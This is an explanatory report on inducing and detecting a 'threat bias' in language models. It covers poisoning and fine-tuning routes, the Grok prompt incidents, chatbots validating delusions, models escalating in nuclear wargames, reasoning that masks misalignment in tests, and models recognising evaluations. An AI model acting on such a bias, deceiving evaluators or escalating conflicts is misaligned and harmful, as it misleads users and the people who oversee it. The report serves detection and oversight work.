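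Users would also find the mistake hard to notice. If the model invents a threat, the user locks the door, nothing happens, and the advice seems to have worked, whereas missing a real threat may lead to a burglary and a complaint. The neighbour could correct the misunderstanding but never sees the conversation.

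## Who could do this, and what harm could follow?

Anyone who can change a model's weights, instructions or training data could try to make it more suspicious, and some methods need little more than a laptop. No one is known to have deliberately given a public chatbot a general threat bias, so estimates of the harm rest on related cases: chatbots that agreed with users' delusions, models that acted out conflicts in simulations, and xAI's chatbot Grok, whose behaviour changed abruptly when its instructions changed.

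### What a developer can change

A developer has the most access because it can retrain the model or rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation. Its motive could be commercial. For example, a firm that sells home security might earn more if its assistant describes a customer's neighbour as a threat. An owner might also want the model's answers to reflect their own view of which people are dangerous.

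A single employee may be able to induce such a bias. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to users of the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, video games and a streaming service. According to Newsday (2025), xAI nearly two days later blamed an employee who had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

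This is the closest real case to someone deliberately making a chatbot raise a threat the user hadn't mentioned. But the change concerned one topic, and Grok didn't always endorse the claim. When a computer scientist sent it a photo from a dog show, it called the claim "highly controversial", then gave the arguments of people who believe it.

Accounts of the second episode, in July 2025, differ on the cause. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* xAI blamed a code update on 7 July, which it said had unexpectedly brought back old instructions for 16 hours. Engadget quotes this explanation in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

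After testing Grok's instructions, xAI singled out three: to be unafraid of offending people, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". The company concluded that these had led Grok to ignore its core values in order to engage users, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech.

Someone wrote the instructions deliberately in both episodes, even if xAI never meant the old ones to return. The instructions were text, so xAI could remove them without retraining the model. Users noticed quickly because the output was so strange or offensive, but they might not notice so quickly if a model were merely too suspicious.

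### Customers, redistributors and strangers

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the company that owns the model trains it on them. The customer never sees the weights and needs only an account, money and data that pass the company's checks. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with only 6,000 examples. The bias would normally reach only people who use the customer's own product, but the customer may want that. For instance, a seller of workplace monitoring software might want a model that finds more to report.

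Someone who redistributes open weights faces no such checks. They can download a model, train it, and publish the result or use it to run a chatbot on a website. Milano and Marocco used 1,000 examples and a small adapter, so a threat bias may need little training. The redistributor's main difficulty is attracting users, which gives them a reason to present the altered model as an ordinary or improved copy of a well-known one.

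Researchers had demonstrated both routes with political opinions by 2024. *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?* (Blumenthal, 2024) describes a study of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in which as few as 100 examples could shift a model's ideology, even on topics absent from the data. GPT-3.5 shifted more easily. Later that year, a team led from Brown University trained Llama and Mistral models on pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning answers, using material from Truth Social and Reddit. The computer scientist Sherief Reda says in Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* that the aim was to see whether about a day on a laptop could override the developer's work. The team had not yet tested whether such a model changes anyone's mind.

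Those models are now several generations old, but the motives the researchers listed still apply, and fear could serve any of them. Kristina Lerman, who led the GPT-3.5 study, named political parties and activists who want to spread their beliefs or influence elections, and companies that want to harm competitors or weaken regulation.

A person who plants training data has the least control. They must produce text that someone else will choose to train on, and they may never learn whether it worked. The covert data in Cho and colleagues' study was much less effective when the model that generated it and the model trained on it came from different families, so an attacker would also benefit from knowing which model the victim uses. This route suits someone who wants to damage a rival's product or spread distrust widely and doesn't need a precise result.

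### A dark reading that nobody intended

A company could also create a threat bias by accident if it rewarded a model for keeping users engaged and alarming answers happened to do that. In a common form of reward training, the ideal result is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer *y*, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose the original model gives an alarming reading of the neighbour 10% of the time, and such readings earn one more unit of reward than calm ones because the worried user keeps writing. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds of an alarming reading rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 45%, even if nobody at the company thought about neighbours.

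No known study has shown this happening. Grok's instruction to be engaging is suggestive, but it was part of a prompt, not training, and xAI blamed it together with two other instructions. Research on agreeable models comes closer. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises this research as finding that training on human preferences makes models favour what users already think over the truth, and that training for warmth makes them validate more incorrect beliefs. A model trained in this way would reinforce a user's existing fears, but there is no particular reason to expect it to frighten a calm user.

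### A frightened user

Chatbots have already confirmed false beliefs held by users who reported psychological harm, but nobody has shown that a threat bias contributed to that harm. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the chat histories of 18 such users to test newer models. The histories were cut into stretches of up to 20 messages. After each user message, the new model read the real conversation so far and wrote the next reply. Another model then checked these replies for 16 behaviours, with 77.9% accuracy against human labels.

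Four of the behaviours involve delusions, including endorsing one. In the original conversations, the chatbots' replies showed these behaviours 86.2% of the time, but Moore and colleagues had deliberately selected stretches where the behaviour occurred, so almost any new set of replies would show it less often. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored 50.3% when they ran it again. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, a large drop from that fairer baseline. Results for other companies' models varied widely, from about 13% for a small Qwen model to 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for one version of Grok.

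Longer conversations made the harmful behaviour more common. With GPT-5.4, an extra 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for the chatbot's earlier behaviour in the conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. A company that tests its model only on short conversations would miss these increases.

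These figures cover many kinds of delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot is conscious, and don't count persecutory beliefs separately. Those probably grow in a similar way, though. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) finds that users and chatbots amplify false beliefs in each other, and that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier statements helps sustain them. This may increase a person's conviction and preoccupation. Those two traits, along with distress, distinguish clinical delusions from the odd beliefs many healthy people hold.

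A threat bias could make this process worse by starting it. With an agreeable chatbot, the suspicion has to come from the user, but a biased one could suggest it to someone who had only mentioned that the neighbour stopped outside, and then keep its later replies consistent with that suggestion. This is an inference. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) simulates the later stages in 12-turn conversations. By turns 7 to 9, the simulated user treats the model as their only confidant, and in the last three turns they propose acting on the delusion and ask for help. For a user who fears the neighbour, acting on the delusion could mean confronting them.

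Correcting a frightened user's false claims may not be enough if the model first seems to agree with them, because the user might remember only the apparent agreement. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a reviewer noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's false claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate the conspiracy.

### Moderation, screening and disputes

No known study has put a model with an induced threat bias to work as a moderator, recruiter or mediator, so the harm to people it judges is inferred. A hypothetical example shows why that harm could be serious. Suppose a site receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are abusive, and the original model flags 90 of the abusive messages and 198 (2%) of the harmless ones. If a bias multiplied the odds of a flag by 7.4 for every message, the model would flag about 99 of the abusive messages and about 1,300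 of the harmless ones.

| | Original model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 198 | 1,297 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 7% |

The biased model catches nine more abusive messages but wrongly flags about 1,100 more harmless ones. A manager who looks only at missed abuse would think the model had improved. The wrongly flagged messages would come mostly from people whose writing is ambiguous, such as blunt writers, people who joke with friends, and people writing in a second language. If the same model also handled appeals, it might treat an angry protest as further evidence of hostility.

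Screening raises a similar problem, because applications often contain ambiguous details such as a short job or a dispute with a former employer. In disputes, a bias that applied equally to everyone could still favour the person who complains first, because that person describes the other's conduct and can add a motive for it. A single sentence about a grudge made an unmodified Gemma name hostile motives in most of its answers, and a biased model might need less.

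### Threat in a simulated town

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that perceived threat can make AI agents act with hostility. To study human conflict, the researchers built a virtual town of 25 agents, all running on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each agent had its own job and personality, remembered events, and decided where to go and whom to talk to. The researchers randomly divided the agents into two groups with no history or distinguishing beliefs.

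They then varied realistic threat, which concerns physical safety and resources, and symbolic threat, which concerns values and traditions. The researchers continuously added statements to each agent's perceptions and memories that it did or did not feel each kind of threat from the other group. They ran each of the four combinations ten times, for 40 simulations of three days each, and recorded 527,387 actions. Another language model identified the hostile ones.

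Leaving out the other factors, such as time and recent contact between the groups, the fitted equation for an agent's hourly rate of hostile actions was

$$\ln(\text{rate}) = c + 0.33\,R + 0.16\,S - 0.15\,RS$$

*R* and *S* are 1 when the realistic and symbolic threats, respectively, are present and 0 when they are absent. Realistic threat alone multiplied the rate by $e^{0.33}$, or 1.39. Symbolic threat alone multiplied it by 1.17, and both together by 1.40, so symbolic threat added almost nothing when there was already a realistic threat to agents' physical safety. Friendly or neutral contact between the groups was followed by less hostility in the next hour. Another 160 simulations, which varied the groups' sizes and whether they lived apart, produced the same ranking of threats. In these simulations, hostility came mainly from the majority group, especially when the groups lived apart.

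Abdurahman and colleagues also found separate directions in the model's activations for realistic and symbolic threat, and the statements used in the town moved the activations along the expected directions. They then steered the model in 20 new encounters between members of the two groups, such as a meeting in a café, without telling it that anyone was threatening. GPT-4o rated the responses for hostility from 1 to 5. Steering towards a hostility direction raised the average from 1.63 to 4.44, and steering away lowered it to 1.40.

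Steering towards threat had a much smaller effect (d = 0.55 for realistic threat and 0.78 for symbolic), but it still increased hostility. This supports the idea that a model in a "threatened" internal state treats others worse. However, symbolic threat had the larger effect under steering and the smaller one in the town, so the steering results don't explain the town's results in any simple way.

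The study provides only limited evidence about an induced bias. The researchers told the agents outright that they felt threatened, so the agents' sense of threat did not come from misreading ambiguous acts. The comparison agents received statements denying any threat, so the study measured the difference between alarmed and reassured agents. Agents given neither kind of statement might fall anywhere between. The researchers also chose Mistral because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 had suppressed hostility or refused to produce it in early tests. A threat bias might therefore change how a more restrained model interprets events without making it attack anyone, unless the training also weakened that restraint.

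### Models in nuclear crises

Unmodified models already escalate in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, each player predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

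To test how models deal with ambiguity, the game also occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and told only that player that it was an accident. At least one such accident happened in 86% of games. Opponents saw only the action, so they could not tell whether it was deliberate. GPT-5.2's two all-out nuclear strikes were accidents of this kind, although the model had already chosen very aggressive actions both times. A threat bias would be particularly dangerous here because a biased player would tend to treat an opponent's accident as intended.

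Expecting hostility does not fully explain the escalation, however. Payne scored actions on a scale that rose to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points on average, while Gemini appears to have overestimated its opponents' aggression by 55. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, which fits the idea that expecting hostility leads to escalation. But GPT-5.2, the most trusting of the three, became extremely aggressive when a deadline meant it was about to lose.

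A much larger test suggests that the effect of stated danger varies between models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all were threats. Jensen and colleagues then added sentences saying that the situation endangered the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

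Since both sentences appeared together, the increase may come from mentioning the strike and not from the danger. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five attempts at an escalation question only 43% of the time. Anyone testing a biased model for escalation would therefore need many repetitions to distinguish a real change from chance. Neither study used a model with an induced bias, so the claim that such a bias would cause more escalation is an inference.

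### Fear of a group

The Grok episodes show that a deployed chatbot can spread hostile political messages to a large audience. Accounts of the episodes document the messages but include no measurements of their effect on readers. Unlike private advice, public replies can also reach people who never asked the chatbot anything.

Someone who wanted to spread fear of a group would do better with a model biased against that group than with one that had a general threat bias, which would also cast suspicion on the intended audience. Cho and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can produce a bias against a specific group. But a general threat bias could still support a campaign if users asked about events involving the group, such as the opening of a mosque or a refugee hostel, and the model's answers attributed a sinister purpose to them.

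In the simulated town, realistic threat greatly increased hateful language. Favouring one's own group predicted hostile actions in later hours, but hateful language did not. This is some reason not to assume that hateful messages lead directly to hostile acts. However, agents who already believed that the other group threatened them may have learned little more from hateful messages, so the result is weak evidence about readers who start without that belief.

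### Who answers for an altered model?

Under current EU guidance, a person who adds a threat bias with a small fine-tune would almost certainly not take on the duties of a model provider. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, among other things, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

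If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. A common estimate for training is six operations per weight per token. Suppose someone trains a model of eight billion weights on 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each, three times over:

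$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (6 \times 10^5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{16}$$

This is less than a millionth of even the lower threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²².

The underlying test is broader than computation: whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the Commission leaves the degree of change to case-by-case assessment. The guidelines are also not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a threat bias changes a model's disposition and may leave its capabilities almost untouched, so the case would be difficult to bring even without the threshold.

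Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would mostly have to document the change and the new training data. If the model has systemic risk, however, such a modifier must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The original developer can't use this exemption for its own changes. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines treat any later training by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout that lifecycle. It is debatable whether a threat bias counts as a systemic risk. The Act's definition covers serious effects on public health or fundamental rights, but only for risks specific to the most capable models, and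 Milano and Marocco produced their bias in a small model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by restricting access to a model and fining its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

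Someone who only plants data would not become a provider, and the company that trained on it would keep its own duties. Other laws may still apply to any of these people, since the Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act. The Act also has rules for how organisations use AI, with stricter ones for high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants. These stricter rules could matter more to a person rejected by a suspicious model, but the EU has postponed them. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, they will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

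## Would tests of the model's answers reveal it?

Tests of a model's answers should reveal a strong threat bias if they include events with a known explanation and the testers have a trusted earlier version for comparison. Weak biases are much harder to detect. A model that reasons before it answers may hide even a large change, though the evidence for this comes from models trained on harmful medical advice. No known study has tested a model with an induced threat bias on matched harmless and hostile events, and Milano and Marocco used questionnaires and sentence completions.

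### Telling bias from skill

A tester needs several versions of the same event, differing in one detail, to distinguish a model that spots danger well from one that sees it everywhere. In the ambiguous version, a neighbour stops and looks at the house. In the benign version, he is also holding a parcel addressed to it, and in the hostile version, he photographs the locks and tries the side gate. A model that treats the neighbour the same way in every version will get some of them wrong. The psychologists' 15 scenes are less suitable because each tells a different story, so a model's answers may depend on the story as well as the evidence.

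In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used matched questions to test when models answer that someone should act. One set covered using a humidifier or a dehumidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. Every question required the same knowledge, and whether a given tool would help depended only on the state of the room.

They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the readiness to give one answer. For threat bias, the hit rate *H* is the share of hostile scenes that the model calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of benign scenes that it calls hostile. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) is zero. Sensitivity *d′* and criterion *c* are then

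$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher *d′* means the model is better at telling hostile scenes from benign ones. A negative *c* means it is biased toward calling scenes hostile. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.85 | 0.18 | 1.95 | −0.06 |
| Suspected model | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.39 | −0.95 |

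For the original model, *z*(0.85) is 1.036 and *z*(0.18) is −0.915. Their difference is 1.95, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, is −0.06. The suspected model catches more of the hostile scenes, but it also calls 60% of the benign ones hostile, and its criterion has shifted a long way towards calling scenes hostile.

It is less certain that the suspected model has become worse at distinguishing the scenes. The formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among hostile scenes as among benign ones, in which case a model that changes only its criterion gains one unit of *z*(*H*) for each unit of *z*(*F*). Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models over 168,000 factual trials and found gains well below one, some as low as 0.52. The gain between the two rows of the table is also 0.52, so a change of criterion alone could explain both rows. A tester can check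 this by asking for a threat rating from 1 to 10, then calculating hits and false alarms at several cut-offs. Cacioli also found that temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, affected both sensitivity and criterion, so both versions need the same temperature.

Raising the scores of all hostile readings by the same amount, as in the first section's softmax example, mainly changes the criterion and barely affects sensitivity. In the moderated website example, the bias lowered sensitivity only from 3.34 to 3.30 but moved the criterion from 0.39 to −0.53.

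Training can produce this kind of change. Dong and colleagues steered four models towards acting more readily, then trained each model on its steered copy's answers. The criterion moved, but sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift also appeared on six other benchmarks. Accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and fell where it had been too ready. If the original model attributes too little malice, as Wu and Shi found with the whistleblower, a threat bias could therefore improve its accuracy at first.

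A preference for the word "no" can also look like a criterion. Dong and colleagues separated the two by asking some questions in reverse, for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference for "no" explained nearly all the apparent caution. For threat bias, if *t* is the real criterion for seeing a threat and *b* is the preference for "no", then asking "Is he a threat?" measures *t* + *b* and asking "Is he harmless?" measures *t* − *b*, so the average of the two is *t*.

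The ambiguous scenes have no correct answer, so they aren't part of these calculations. Comparing the two versions' answers to these scenes is fair only if the rest of the prompt stays the same. In the study by Fong and colleagues, 30.5% of the explanations that eight ordinary models gave for ambiguous events were negative. The figure rose to 38.9% when the user mentioned symptoms of depression, though the event was the same. Asking about the same event repeatedly also made the models' answers more certain.

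Telling a model how common a threat is should change its answers, because any given case is more likely to be a threat when threats are common, but models may adjust by the wrong amount. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, told models what share of a set of texts was AI-written and asked them to classify each text. Models without assistant training mostly adjusted too little, and most of the finished assistants adjusted too much. A tester should therefore give both versions of the model the same base rate, or give neither one.

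### What a questionnaire can show

A paranoia questionnaire shows which statements a model favours, but this is weak evidence of how it will judge a user's neighbour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ranked the values and personality traits of each of eight open models, both by its questionnaire answers and by the probabilities it gave to various replies to real users' questions. Rankings from two questionnaires about the same traits had average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality, but the correlations between questionnaire rankings and reply rankings were only 0.11 to 0.31.

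People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies were not just measuring something else. Song and colleagues think the models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and give a consistent, respectable answer. When they reworded the items to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. The study didn't test paranoia, but paranoia questionnaires are at least as easy to recognise.

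A high paranoia score may also reflect how a model tends to answer questionnaires in general. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores. This component partly reflected how willingly models claimed inner experiences and partly how far they gave socially desirable answers. A model that agrees with a statement about feeling persecuted is both claiming a feeling and admitting something unflattering. Training that made it more willing to do either could therefore raise its paranoia score without changing how it interprets events.

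This cannot fully explain Milano and Marocco's result. Their paranoid Qwen model scored low on depression, although a depression questionnaire also covers unpleasant feelings. So the difference between its paranoia and depression scores is better evidence than the paranoia score alone.

The opposite error is also possible, because a biased model may give answers that look good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, described themselves more favourably when told they were taking a personality survey. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites evidence that models avoid reporting less desirable values when asked directly but reveal them when asked indirectly.

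*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) examines another remedy, which is to make the model choose between statements that sound equally desirable. For instance, the model might choose between giving neighbours the benefit of the doubt and keeping a careful record of what they do, rather than between trusting people and believing in plots. Such a test still needs to be validated for models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes earlier studies in which the patterns among models' answers did not match the traits that the same tests measure in people.

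### Scoring what the model writes

Free answers are closer to what users see, but someone has to score them. Lyu and colleagues trained two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Flan-T5-Large, to score people's written explanations for hostility. They used explanations from 85 adults with traumatic brain injury and 85 without, training on half the participants' answers and testing on the rest. GPT-3.5's scores correlated at 0.93 with the average of two trained raters. The model also reproduced the gap between the groups on ambiguous scenes, with averages of 1.98 and 1.68 compared with the raters' 1.97 and 1.69.

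Agreement was lower for a new sample of students. On ambiguous scenes, GPT-3.5's hostility scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ratings, while the two human raters correlated at 0.87 with each other. These correlations were 0.54 and 0.78 for scores of how aggressively the students said they would respond. On deliberate and accidental scenes, GPT-3.5's aggression scores matched the human ratings much more closely (0.92 and 0.89), but its hostility scores did not (0.77 and 0.71).

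All those answers came from people, who tend to answer briefly. A chatbot may write that the neighbour is probably harmless and then give three paragraphs of advice on cameras and locks, so testers would have to check the scorer against human ratings of such answers. They should also score the explanation separately from the recommended response, as the questionnaire does, because a model can advise caution without assuming bad intent.

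A scorer's mistakes do less damage in a comparison than in a single measurement. Suppose it recognises a share *s* of hostile answers and wrongly marks a share *f* of the others as hostile. If *p* is the true rate of hostile answers, the measured rate is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and the measured difference between two models is

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (s - f)\,(p_2 - p_1)$$

With *s* at 0.80 and *f* at 0.05, a true rise of 20 percentage points would appear as 15. The errors shrink a real difference but cannot create a false one. This holds only if *s* and *f* are the same for both models. If the biased model has learned to phrase its suspicions as sensible precautions, *s* may fall for that model alone, and the bias could disappear from the results.

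### A test that measures its own precision

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) presents the most careful method for detecting changes in a model's disposition. The paper did not measure threat bias, but testers could use the same design with ambiguous, benign and hostile scenes.

Kaplan used three sets of questions, or batteries. The first had 30 questions about whether the model would decline more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. The second had 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions came in six paraphrases. The third had 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sorted the replies into aligned and not aligned, counting hedged replies as not aligned. Its labels matched the reviewers' on 96% of the replies that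 took a clear position.

To check how the test responds to a real change, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The versions had different shares of subtly harmful answers but the same questions and amount of training. Kaplan mainly compared them with a version trained only on correct answers, to separate the effects of the harmful content from those of fine-tuning in general. This was necessary because Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points even after training on correct answers alone.

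Kaplan also ran a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions and settings, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the first battery. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, and 2% to 16% came from the scorer, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the scorer would.

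These checks let Kaplan state the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. On the first battery, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. On the harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points.

An overall safety score can hide a change in one kind of behaviour. In an earlier trial, a Qwen model trained entirely on harmful advice did not differ detectably from the version trained on correct advice when scores were averaged over seven kinds of behaviour, yet its score on self-interest had fallen by about 18 points. An average could hide a threat bias in the same way, and the bias might not affect the results of any of Kaplan's three batteries.

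### Reasoning can hide the change

Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this setting on and off. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest, compared with the version trained on correct advice. It also shows how often Qwen gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
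|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning off, Qwen's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share of the training data grew, but with reasoning on, the same model showed no detectable change until that share reached 90%. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, also shifted. Companies sometimes turn reasoning off to save time and money, and a tester who used only Qwen's normal setting, with reasoning on, would have passed a model whose answers were aligned 30 percentage points less often with it off.

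Readings of Qwen's activations also showed the change. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value with entirely harmful data. But training on correct advice also moved that reading, by about twice as much as the harmful content added, so the reading alone shows only that the model has changed.

Letting the model reason briefly before answering hid most of the shift. In a separate run at 75% harmful data, the drop on self-interest was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with up to 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off before it finished. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or one repeated sentence, a drop of 23 points shrank to 15, though this result is less certain. At 75%, the model's reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, and less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning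 followed by an aligned answer, so the model was not forming harmful plans and then concealing them in its answers.

Kaplan offers two main explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Alternatively, reasoning may restore the influence of the model's original safety training. Reasoning also pushed every version close to 100% aligned, which left little room for differences between them, but this effect is too small to explain a 30-point gap.

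The two main explanations lead to different predictions about threat bias. Milano and Marocco's training examples contained only option numbers, with no reasoning. If the training format is responsible, reasoning might hide a bias installed this way. If safety training is responsible, reasoning might hide the bias much less, because warning someone about a neighbour resembles the caution that safety training encourages. Testing one biased model with and without reasoning would help to decide between the explanations.

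Reasoning can also make a model look worse. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an older relative of Kaplan's model, and found that its measure of misalignment rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens. The paper links the rise to greater vulnerability to disturbances in the input. So neither testing with reasoning nor testing without it is reliably stricter.

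Kaplan's result also comes from one small model, with only one training run for most of the harmful shares. It depended on the treatment of long reasoning too. When the model used up its tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. In the run that instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and required an answer, a drop of about 4 points was detectable at the 75% harmful share.

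### How many answers are enough?

Small samples can make a real bias look like chance and chance look like a bias. To detect a change from a rate $p_1$ to a rate $p_2$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about this many independent answers from each model:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. If the original model gives a hostile reading of 10% of benign scenes and the suspected one of 15%, the tester needs about 680 answers from each model to detect the difference. With only 100 answers each, the tester would detect it less than one time in five. If the bias raised the rate to 30%, about 60 answers from each model would be enough.

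Comparing models on rare behaviour takes far more answers. Kaplan points out that published rates of misalignment in open models are often below 1%, and that distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. The number is so large because the formula for sample size divides by the square of the difference, which here is only half a percentage point.

Answers to the same question are not independent. If *m* answers to one scene have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, they are worth only

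$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With *ρ* at 0.2, 12 answers are worth 3.75, and 1,000 answers are worth 5. Reaching 680 would take about 180 scenes with 12 answers each, whereas asking about the same few scenes thousands of times would never be enough. Kaplan's paraphrases drew similar answers, so some comparisons had up to three times the variance that independent answers would have given. Nadaf calculates that treating every row as independent in one measurement would have overstated the sample size by a factor of more than 100.

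This also affects some well-known results. Betley and colleagues' main test of emergent misalignment used eight questions, each asked many times, so Kaplan counts only eight independent units. The rise in misaligned answers from zero to about 20% is still striking, but eight questions are little evidence of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere.

Testers need fewer scenes if they give both models the same ones, because differences in difficulty between scenes largely cancel. When they measure many dispositions at once, about one in 20 comparisons will look significant at the 5% level even if nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, estimates the required sample size and corrects for repeated answers and multiple comparisons.

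When a test finds nothing, its report should give the largest change it could have missed. With reasoning on and 75% harmful data, Kaplan could say that any change in self-interest was probably within 3 points. With reasoning off and 25% harmful data, the test found no significant change but could not rule out a drop of 9 points.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test might answer more charitably than it would in normal use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model scored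 highest.

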